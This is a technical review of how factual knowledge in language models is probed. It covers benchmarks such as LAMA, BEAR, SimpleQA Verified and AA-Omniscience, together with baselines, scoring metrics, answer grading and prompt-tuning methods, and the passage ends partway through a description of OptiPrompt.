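# Probing factual knowledge in language models: baseline methods and how to judge a new probe

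## What a factual probe measures

A factual probe tests which facts a language model has stored. The experimenter collects facts about people, places and things, queries the model about each one, and scores the results. Most studies write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The subject and relation form the query, and the object is the gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues) established this approach with LAMA, a benchmark that turns facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) later counted 44 datasets used for factual probing.

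Factual probing first attracted interest because a language model might replace a hand-built database. Developers now have a more immediate reason to measure stored facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) notes that a wrong answer can mean either that the fact is missing or that the model failed to retrieve it. Missing facts call for a larger model or more training data, while failed retrieval calls for changes in post-training or when the model answers. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) lists two further uses, catching fabricated answers and deciding when a model should decline to answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety reason, which is that information a model holds but does not normally express may surface unexpectedly, including information nobody meant it to share.

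### From a question to a probability

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the target model (the model under study) splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, mixing in information from the other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In BERT-base, an early model that learned to fill in blanked-out words, each hidden state has 768 numbers.

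To choose the next word, the model takes the last layer's hidden state $h$ at the final token and computes

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from training. The logits $z$ are raw scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The second formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "London", with logits 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

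Only now does an answer appear. Under greedy decoding the model emits the most probable token, here "Paris"; under sampling it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Lyon" would come out about one time in nine. For an answer $a$ of several tokens in reply to a question $q$, the probability is a product:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.8 each give the whole answer a probability of 0.51, which is one reason comparing answers of different lengths takes some care.

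### Four levels of access

An experimenter can break into this chain at different points, and each point has its own standard method.

| What the experimenter sees | Standard method | Applied to (France, capital, Paris) |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | Text-only baseline: a predictor that gets the words of the question or answer and nothing from the target model | Guess "Paris" because it is a common answer in other facts |
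| Emitted answer | Prompt baseline: ask the target model and read its reply | Ask for the capital of France and look for "Paris" |
| Output probabilities | Output baseline: use the probabilities of tokens or answers | Check whether "Paris" gets a higher probability than "Lyon" |
| Hidden states | Classifier probe: train a small model, usually linear, to predict a property from the vectors | Predict from the hidden states whether "Paris" is a correct answer |

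A probing method with more access to the model must beat the best method with less. The model computes its output probabilities from the last hidden state with one multiplication and a softmax, and its answer depends on those probabilities. A classifier on hidden states can therefore score well just by predicting the model's answer. The hidden states are in turn computed from the input text. If Italian-sounding names predict Italian birthplaces, a classifier can pick up that pattern from the hidden states as well as from the names, and its success is then not evidence that the model stores the facts.

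Simple baselines can do surprisingly well on factual probes. With hand-written prompts, BERT-base gets 31.1% of LAMA's main set of facts right. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-counting model, on a separate collection of facts. Using only the words in each subject's name, the classifier got 24.6% right.

The word "best" in the rule also matters. Gekhman and colleagues compared a classifier probe with three output baselines. On Llama-3-8B, the probe beat the strongest baseline by a relative 14% on average, and the other two by considerably more. Testing only the weaker two would have made the advantage of hidden states look much larger.

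In practice the levels overlap somewhat. Sampling a thousand replies gives a rough estimate of the output probabilities without direct access to them, at least for answers likely enough to appear. For many commercial models, outside researchers cannot choose the level. Calderon and colleagues used only emitted answers because they wanted to include frontier models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

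### Accuracy, precision at k and AUC

Petroni and colleagues list sample predictions from BERT-large. Five of them show how the common scores work. A log probability closer to zero means a more probable answer.

| Query | Gold answer | Top prediction | Log probability | Rank of gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolphe Adam died in … | Paris | Paris | −0.5 | 1 |
| iPod Touch is produced by … | Apple | Apple | −1.6 | 1 |
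| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in … | Florence | Rome | −1.8 | 2 |
| English bulldog is a subclass of … | dog | dogs | −0.3 | 3 |
| JDK is developed by … | Oracle | IBM | −2.0 | below 5 |

Accuracy is the share of facts for which the model's answer matches the gold answer. Here it is two out of five, or 40%. Precision at k is the share of facts for which the gold answer is among the model's k most probable candidates. Precision at 1 is also 40%, and precision at 5 is 80%, since only one gold answer, Oracle, falls outside the top five.

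AUC measures how well a score separates correct items from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Here the items are the five top predictions, and the score is each prediction's log probability. Two correct and three incorrect predictions make six pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in four of them and "dogs" scores higher in the other two, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Accepting "dogs" for "dog" would raise accuracy to 60% and AUC to 1.

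*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured how spread out the output probabilities of 16 open models were at the first token of each answer. On English questions, this spread separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between about 0.6 and 0.85. This AUC measures how well a model's uncertainty tracks its mistakes, so a model could get most questions wrong and still score highly.

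Accuracy can mislead when some answers are much more common than others. In LAMA, more than half of the gold answers for "native language" are French. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that always giving each relation's most common answer scores 22.0%, but only 2.2% when accuracy is computed separately for each distinct answer and then averaged.

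### What "know" can mean

Petroni and colleagues said that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence that states it. This is easy to check, but rewording the sentence can change the model's answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

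One response is to require the right answer under every wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 models. Accuracy was clearly lower under this standard than on the original wording, and clearly higher when a right answer to any wording counted. Averages hide most of the changes on individual questions. Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, whether the researchers graded the original wording or took a majority vote across wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences may not involve a right answer at all, because the graders labelled unattempted questions separately and a switch from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a difference. Qwen-3 0.6B scored 0.0% on the factual benchmark SimpleQA, and its verdicts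 still differed on 9% of questions.

Calderon and colleagues use a weak and a strong standard. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. It "knows" the fact only if it correctly answers all four plain questions, two of which are reversed, giving the object and asking for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The definitions account for some of that gap, since one success is enough for encoding and one failure rules out knowing. They probably don't explain all of it, because most of the models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did noticeably worse when they could pick it from a list.

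A model may rank a correct answer highly without being able to generate it, so Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as scoring correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The score can come from the output probabilities or from a classifier on hidden states, and the two can differ sharply. In 9% of their questions, the classifier scored the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. In these cases, some information about the fact can be decoded from the hidden states, but a user of the model would never see it.

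Philosophy does not settle what counts as knowledge in a language model. Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists. The two groups preferred different definitions. One of the stricter definitions also requires a model to believe everything that follows from the fact, which a test of isolated triples cannot establish.

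Changing the measure can easily reverse the conclusion about whether a model knows an answer. Zhao and colleagues compared six methods for deciding this. One asks the model for a confidence score, and another adds a "none of the above" option and treats that choice as a sign of ignorance. For Mistral-7B, these two agreed on 54% of questions from MMLU, an academic knowledge test, and on 7% of questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. Both methods work by prompting, so the disagreement can't come from examining the model's internals. The methods differ greatly in how often they classify an answer as unknown, which alone produces a lot of disagreement. AUC avoids this problem because it needs no cut-off between "knows" and "does not know".

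### Lower bounds, and what training does to them

When a model answers a plain prompt correctly, the answer came from somewhere other than the prompt. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, BERT's top answer to "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but its top answer to "DirectX is created by" was Microsoft, which is correct. They raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by finding better prompts and combining them, without changing the model. A prompt baseline is therefore usually read as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

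The bound can be quite loose. Sok and colleagues supplied the first token of the gold answer and let the model continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come from just starting the reply. But the correct token gives away part of the answer, so the researchers call these errors "cue-recoverable" and test separately whether the model had stored the fact.

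Even with plain prompts, the bound holds only if correct answers are not guesses. For example, a model that gives Rome as the birthplace of everyone with an Italian name will sometimes be right by chance.

Training a prompt or a probe weakens the argument much further. Zhong and colleagues replaced the words of the prompt with vectors and tuned these on facts that did not overlap with the test set, which raised BERT-base's score to 48.6%. Tuning can still teach a prompt to guess test answers, even though Dante's birthplace should reveal nothing about John Donne's, because some relations have one very common answer and some names contain the answer, as with the maker of the BMW M Coupe. The same tuning produced some correct answers from a copy of BERT with random weights, which had stored no facts. A classifier probe also learns from labelled facts, so it too may learn to guess answers that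 the model does not store.

A trained method's score reflects both what the model stored and what the method learned, and separating the two requires control experiments. The score can overstate the model's stored knowledge, or understate it when training fails to find a good prompt. On the relations between countries and their capitals, BERT-base scored 68.0% with hand-written prompts and at most 60.7% with tuned ones.

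## Choosing the facts and the benchmark

A tester can rule out many lucky guesses before running any control experiment by choosing facts whose answers are hard to guess. Much of the practical advice on choosing them comes from defects that researchers found in LAMA after 2019 and from the benchmarks they built in response.

### How LAMA works

LAMA draws its facts from four sources. The largest is T-REx, a collection of triples from the public database Wikidata, each paired with a Wikipedia sentence that states it. Petroni and colleagues used 41 of its relations, with up to 1,000 facts each. They took places of birth, dates of birth and places of death from Google-RE, a set of facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia. ConceptNet supplied common-sense facts, such as that ravens can fly. The researchers also rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as sentences with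 a gap.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses one handwritten template for each T-REx and Google-RE relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". To test a fact, it replaces [S] with the subject's name, leaves [O] blank, and has the model rank candidate words for the blank.

Two restrictions kept the comparison between models fair. Every gold answer had to be a single token, because scores for longer answers also depend on generation settings, such as how to correct for length. The models also ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their vocabularies shared. ELMo's full vocabulary had about 800,000 tokens and BERT's had about 30,000, so ELMo would otherwise have had to rank the right answer above far more wrong ones.

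Petroni and colleagues used three baselines. The frequency baseline gives each relation's most common answers, counted in the test data itself, so no fixed answer could score higher. The second baseline is a relation extractor, a program that finds triples in text. The researchers gave it the sentences that state the test facts, and in a stronger version they also matched names to entities for it. That version got credit for Florence if it found any birthplace in the sentence about Dante, even if it picked the wrong person and the wrong city. The baseline for the SQuAD questions was DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer.

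| Source | Facts | Frequency baseline | Relation extractor, with help | DrQA | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4% | 7.6% | – | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% | – | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8% | – | – | 15.6% | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 37.5% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

These scores are precision at 1. The T-REx result was striking in 2019 because BERT-large, which could not look anything up, came within two points of a program that was given the relevant sentences. Scores varied a lot by type of relation. BERT-large got 74.5% on the two one-to-one relations, which link countries and capitals, but 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects. It got 1.4% on dates of birth.

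The T-REx result looks less impressive next to the frequency baseline, because BERT-large beat a fixed answer by only about ten points. Petroni and colleagues also found that accuracy rose somewhat with how often the object appeared in BERT's training text (a correlation of 0.2), but not with how often the subject appeared (−0.05). One would expect roughly this pattern if part of the score came from favouring common answers.

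### Answers that the question gives away

Some subjects, such as the BMW M Coupe, have names that contain the answer. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020) removed facts about such subjects from LAMA to build LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"). They also removed facts about people when BERT could guess the answer from the person's name alone.

Skewed answers are a separate problem. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, point to the relation between places and continents, where the gold answer is Antarctica for 72% of the facts because random sampling from Wikidata had filled the relation with obscure islands. A model that always answers "Antarctica" would score 72%, and a model that knows the continent of every country but not of islands such as Umber Island could do worse.

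WikiUNI, by Cao and colleagues (2021), fixes the skew by giving every answer in a relation the same number of subjects. But this made the relations uneven in size. As Wiland and colleagues note, seven of the 41 relations make up more than half of WikiUNI, so an average over all its facts mostly reflects those seven.

### Long answers and several right answers

The single-token rule limits which facts LAMA can include, and the limit depends on the model. One version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens and another keeps it whole. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 United Nations members and found that the rule excludes 32% of them for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and 88% for RoBERTa, a similar model that splits words differently. In LAMA, the rule removes 90% of the facts about capitals and every fact about musical instruments for RoBERTa-base. The more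 models a tester compares, the fewer facts remain that all of them can answer in one token.

Relations with several right answers cause errors in the other direction. If LAMA's gold answer for "Germany shares a border with" is Poland, "Denmark" counts as wrong. As a partial remedy, Petroni and colleagues describe removing the other correct answers from the candidates before ranking, but this works only for answers the database has recorded. In their own sample predictions for "Sodium sulfide consists of", BERT-large ranked sulfur, which is equally correct, above the gold answer, sodium.

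KAMEL, by Kalo and Fichtel (2022), addresses both problems. It has 234 relations, and answers can be of any length. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model then generates any number of answers. The score combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave). KAMEL requires a model that can generate text from left to right, so it cannot test BERT.

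### Ranking whole sentences: BEAR

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to work on both kinds of model. It gives the model a complete sentence for each possible answer and checks which sentence the model assigns the highest probability, instead of asking for a word.

A tester can check the fact (Uganda, capital, Kampala) with the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]." With four possible answers, the tester writes one sentence for each and scores it by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. The last column below shows the scores converted to shares with the softmax formula from the previous section.

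| Sentence | Log probability | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 7% |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 2% |

Kampala ranks first, so the model gets the item right. All four sentences open with the same words, so only the answers can affect the ranking. The real benchmark uses longer lists of answers, with about 23 on average for most relations and up to 60 for one-to-one relations like this one.

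Models like BERT do not produce probabilities from left to right, so the researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities the model gives these tokens. When they hide a token, they also hide any later pieces of the same word. Otherwise the model could easily predict the earlier pieces of a rare name from its ending, and long names would look too probable.

Adding the log probabilities of an answer's tokens works better than averaging them. Suppose a one-token answer has a log probability of −2, and a three-token answer has −4, −1 and −0.1. The sums are −2 and −5.1, so the short answer scores higher. The averages are −2 and −1.7, so the long answer scores higher, but only because its last two tokens were easy to predict from its first.

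BEAR's facts also differ from LAMA's. It has 7,731 items in 60 relations, and within each relation, every answer is correct for the same number of items. It excludes subjects whose names overlap with the answer, relations that change over time (such as where someone lives), and relations whose answers are often incomplete in Wikidata. It includes only subjects and objects whose Wikipedia pages had at least 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. Each relation has three templates, and the score is the average over them.

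Random guessing scores 4.7% on BEAR, BERT-base scores 18.4%, and Llama-2-13B, the best of the 22 models in the 2024 study, scores 66.9%. On the relations that BEAR and LAMA share, models score lower on BEAR's facts even when BEAR's ranking method is used for both, so the gap comes from the facts. BEAR's name filter compares spellings, so a person's name can still suggest their country of birth, which is one of the benchmark's relations. A tester who uses that relation needs a text-only baseline.

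Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025), in *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, turned BEAR into a software package and public leaderboard. The package reports scores by relation and by subject area, and can show which answers a model favours. On the continent relation, which is now balanced, RoBERTa-base favours South America and Antarctica and gets 45% right. Mistral-7B gets 98% right, so that relation no longer distinguishes between good models.

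They also showed how much the test format can affect results. They trained BERT further on scientific abstracts and measured how many facts it had forgotten. On the same LAMA facts, the measured loss was much larger when BERT filled in blanks than when it ranked sentences. After this training, BERT's top completions for "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". The model had adopted the style of scientific prose, which showed up as lost knowledge in the fill-in test. Ranking avoids this problem because every option is a language. It also makes the task easier, so a good BEAR score is not evidence that the model would produce the answer when asked.

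### Question sets for current models

BEAR needs the probability of every token in a sentence, so tests of the best commercial models use plain questions instead and grade the replies.

Two older sets remain common in research on smaller open models, and both consist of questions made from Wikidata triples with templates. Sciavolino and colleagues (2021) created EntityQuestions to test search systems, and Gekhman and colleagues drew on it to compare hidden states with output probabilities. PopQA, by Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), has about 14,000 questions and records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page. In their tests, models did far better on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects and did little better on the most obscure ones.

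*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) also groups its facts by popularity, across 134 types of property. In its tests of 31 models, pretrained models recalled more facts than instruction-tuned versions of the same models. A score for the instruction-tuned version may therefore understate what the original model stored.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 short questions, mostly on obscure facts. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found a number of faults in it. For example, 119 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all answers are dates. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 of these, about one in eight, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The final version has 1,000 questions.

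They also removed questions whose source websites ask AI companies not to use their pages. This matters for a factual probe because if only one or two sites state an obscure fact and a model's developer complies with their requests, the model may never have been trained on it.

The cleaning should have made the test easier, but average scores stayed about the same because Haas and colleagues also selected for difficulty. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This may have affected the ranking. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 points lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Some of GPT-4o's drop probably comes from the selection, since its wrong answers were used to pick the questions.

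Calling a search tool brings models close to a perfect score, so a tester has to switch such tools off.

AA-Omniscience is broader and more professional in its subject matter. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. A sample question in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $N$ the number of questions, the main score is

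$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{N}.$$

A second score, the hallucination rate, is $i/(N-c)$. Among the questions the model did not get right, this is the share it answered incorrectly rather than partially or not at all.

The instruction to hold back makes stored facts harder to measure. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It got 54.1% of those right, which was 19.2% of all the questions. GPT-4.1 attempted nearly every question and got 39.8% right. These figures don't show which model had stored more facts, because Claude Opus 4 might have correctly answered some of the questions it skipped. A tester who wants to measure storage should require an answer to every question and deal with guessing separately.

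### Where the best models stand in late 2026

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, shared by GPT-5 and Grok 4, and only three of 36 models had an index above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. During 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, recorded 57% for GPT-5.5 and later 67% for Claude Fable 5.1.

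In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the v1.1 index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index, but Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its index of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and its accuracy works out at about 59%, with wrong answers to about 5% of the questions. Someone choosing a model for legal research might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, but someone asking how many facts a model has stored would look first at accuracy, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads by about nine points.

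One of the two measures can also improve while the other gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. Opus 5 answered more often than its predecessor when it was unsure.

AA-Omniscience therefore still separates the best models, on accuracy and even more on what they do when they don't know the answer. SimpleQA Verified separated them well in September 2025, when scores ranged from 11.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That spread is a poor guide to how the best models compare now, given how fast scores rose on AA-Omniscience over the following year. Haas and colleagues describe older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions as too easy for leading models.

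A benchmark that separates the best models can be useless for probing a small one. Comparing probes requires both facts that the target model gets right and facts that it gets wrong, and AUC can't be computed without both. Qwen-3 0.6B scored 0.0% on SimpleQA, so that benchmark can't be used to compare probes on this model. BEAR, PopQA and EntityQuestions suit small open models better. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of the original AA-Omniscience questions, to keep the rest out of training data. Those 600 questions are enough to rank models but not many for training a classifier.

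### Picking relations and subjects

The safest relations have many possible answers, none much more common than the rest, and exactly one right answer for each subject. Guessable answers inflate the score, usually more for a trained probe than for a plain prompt. If several answers are right and the gold list has only one, the score is too low. Calderon and colleagues add that a question should specify the kind of answer required and the level of detail. "Where was she born?" could be answered with a hospital, a city or a country.

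A model's average score can depend heavily on how well known the subjects are. Suppose a model gets 80% of well-known facts right and 20% of obscure ones. The same model scores 74% on a set that is nine-tenths well known and 26% on one that is nine-tenths obscure. Reporting results separately for each level of popularity avoids this problem. Random sampling from Wikidata yields mostly obscure subjects, which favours models trained heavily on Wikipedia, as Wiland and colleagues argue in the case of LAMA. A set of famous subjects may be too easy, with nearly every model getting everything right.

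It also matters whether the model could have learned the facts. For one question set in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Wikipedia must support every answer, and almost all developers train on Wikipedia. A wrong answer then points more towards failed recall than towards a fact the model never saw.

Selecting facts for difficulty can bias a comparison of probes. If a tester keeps only the questions that the target model failed, the prompt baseline starts near zero by construction. Some of those failures were due to the prompt's wording, and almost any second method will recover a few of them. The new probe will then seem to find facts that prompting misses, even though a second prompt might have found them too.

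### Facts after the training cutoff

A model cannot have stored a fact that became public after its training data ended. If a tenth of the questions are about such facts, a model with perfect recall would still score only about 90%, and a newer model would beat an older one just because its training data is more recent. Jackson and colleagues estimate when the answer to each question first became public. They accept a small advantage for newer models, because users benefit from recent knowledge, and fewer than 2% of their questions depend on information from 2025. That reasoning suits a guide for buyers, but a study of memory should leave such facts out of the main score.

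Facts from after the cutoff can still be useful as a check. If a model or a probe gets them right, it must be guessing, unless the stated cutoff is wrong. Datasets about invented people serve a similar purpose.

Facts that change cause a related problem, because a model that gives last year's prime minister may have stored exactly what was in its training data. Researchers can avoid this by choosing facts that do not change or by putting the date in the question, as in an example from *The FACTS Leaderboard* about who was US president in 1995.

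### Grading the answers

Grading is trivial when the model picks from a fixed list, but when it writes a reply, the tester has to decide whether the reply matches the gold answer. There are two common ways to automate this decision.

String matching compares the reply with the gold answer directly, so it is free and gives the same result every time. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because it rejects "sasha and malia obama" when the gold answer is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". Searching for the gold answer anywhere in the reply is too lenient. For example, the grading instructions of Jackson and colleagues include a question about who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The gold answer is Carl Ginet, and the model replies that it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. A text search would count this reply as correct. It also favours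 long replies, since a model that lists ten candidates has ten chances to mention the right one.

Alternatively, another language model can judge each reply. It can recognise a paraphrase or a refusal, but it also makes mistakes. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade the same replies ten times and looked at those where its verdicts differed most. The judge was inconsistent about replies with extra information, approximate numbers and half-refusals. They rewrote its instructions to grade only the direct answer and to count a reply with several candidate answers as an attempt only if it settles on one.

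Each numeric gold answer now includes an acceptable range. Small counts must match exactly, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. For example, there were 8,282 UN volunteers in 2019, and an answer of 8,333, which the old judge rejected, now counts as correct. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. This 1.9-point gain is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the second- and third-placed models on the final benchmark.

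The judge's instructions need as much checking as the questions. The AA-Omniscience instructions tell the judge to accept "100.2 million" for a gold answer of "100 million" but to count "28.1 million" as only partly correct for a gold answer of 28. They also tell it to accept 1.75 metres for someone who is 1.73 metres tall. Haas and colleagues use the same example, but their range ends at 1.74, so they would mark that answer wrong.

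The choice of judge also matters. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the humans more closely than GPT-5 did. Changing the judge later can shift results a little. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the judges for its overall index in August, scores rose slightly and rankings stayed mostly the same.

A small shift like that is harmless in a table where the same judge grades every model. It is more serious when a new probe beats a baseline by two or three points and different judges graded the two methods. For a classifier probe, grading errors also end up in the training labels, so the probe learns to predict the judge's mistakes along with the facts. Grading a few hundred replies by hand, from all the methods being compared, gives an estimate of how large the errors are and whether they favour one method.

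## Asking the model: prompts and answer scores

The simplest prompt baseline is a handwritten fill-in-the-blank template, or cloze prompt, like LAMA's. It takes little work or compute, because a tester needs only one template per relation and one query per fact. BERT can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, but most current models process text from left to right and can't use anything after the gap, so the gap has to come at the end.

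A direct question, such as "Where was Dante born?", is just as easy to write and suits chat models, which are trained to answer questions. The replies are harder to grade, though, because they may be full sentences. Models without chat training often fail to give a short answer even when the prompt requests one. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) asked the base version of Llama-3-8B for single-word answers, and it gave them only 16% of the time.

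### Adding examples

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba tested it with their dataset MyriadLAMA, which takes its facts from LAMA-UHN and has 100 templates for each relation. They wrote five templates per relation by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and had people remove the bad ones. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across 50,000 random selections of prompts.

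| Prompt | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 33.9% | 26.0 points |
| Four examples from any relation | 48.2% | 22.5 points |
| Four examples from the same relation | 62.9% | 12.2 points |
| Four examples with the same relation and template | 66.2% | 2.9 points |

Four well-chosen examples nearly doubled accuracy and made the choice of template almost irrelevant. They require only a slightly longer prompt and a few known facts per relation, which the tester must keep out of the test set. However, for about a tenth of the facts, the model answered correctly only when the prompt had no examples.

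Examples can raise a model's score without improving its recall. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), the paper that introduced WikiUNI, attributes their benefit mainly to showing the model what type of answer to give. "Dante was born in 1265" is true, but it counts as wrong if the gold answer is Florence, and an example that names a city prevents that mistake. The example also makes a lucky guess somewhat more likely, since the model guesses only among cities.

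### Lists with no question at all

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, prompted models with examples alone, without a question. To ask for Einstein's year of birth, they gave the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue. The model has to work out the relation from the pairs. One pair was not enough for Llama-2-7B, which continued "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg" with 2007 but gave the correct year, 1939, when it had four pairs. The researchers settled on 50 pairs for all models.

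They compared these lists with ordinary prompts on 12 relations and four open models. On average, the models produced the right answer for 45% of facts with handwritten prompts and 61% with lists. The gap was smaller, 71% against 78%, when the models only had to rank the right answer above 99 others of the same kind. Much of the lists' advantage in free answers therefore came from getting the form of the answer right.

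The examples in a bare list probably matter more than the absence of a question. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Wu and colleagues put ordinary wording back between the subjects and objects. Accuracy stayed about the same for some models and fell slightly for others. A bare list is attractive mainly because it has no wording to tune, so nobody can pick a phrase that happens to favour their preferred method.

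A list needs 50 correct facts for every relation. Replacing 40 of 200 pairs with invented people hardly changed the probabilities of the other answers, but replacing 40 birth years of real Nobel laureates with wrong ones lowered those probabilities sharply. Errors in the database therefore do more harm than obscure examples.

### Prompts tuned on training facts

A tester with several hundred known facts per relation can use them to search for a better prompt. Three methods developed for BERT do this, each with fewer restrictions on what the prompt may contain than the last.

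LPAQA, by Jiang and colleagues, uses prompts in ordinary English. It finds Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and turns the words between them into a template. It also paraphrases existing templates by translating them into German and back. It then keeps the template with which the model gets the most training facts right. Small changes in wording can matter a lot; replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about players' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points.

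LPAQA can also combine templates by adding up weighted log probabilities:

$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i).$$

Here $x$ is the subject, $y$ a possible answer, $t_i$ a template and $w_i$ its weight. For the developer of DirectX, three templates gave Microsoft log probabilities of −2.21, −1.77 and −2.23. Two of them gave Intel −1.06 and −2.30, and Intel was outside the top five for the other, so its log probability there was below −3.19. With equal weights, Microsoft averages −2.07 and Intel at best −2.18, so the correct answer wins even though the handwritten template gave Intel a higher score. This happens because one very low probability greatly lowers an answer's average log probability.

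AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues (2020), builds prompts that don't have to make sense. It starts with a row of placeholder tokens and replaces them one at a time. It uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find tokens that make the gold answers more likely. For country of citizenship, its prompt includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

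OptiPrompt is the method with which Zhong and colleagues tuned vectors instead of words. The language model itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only the vectors to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s)).$$

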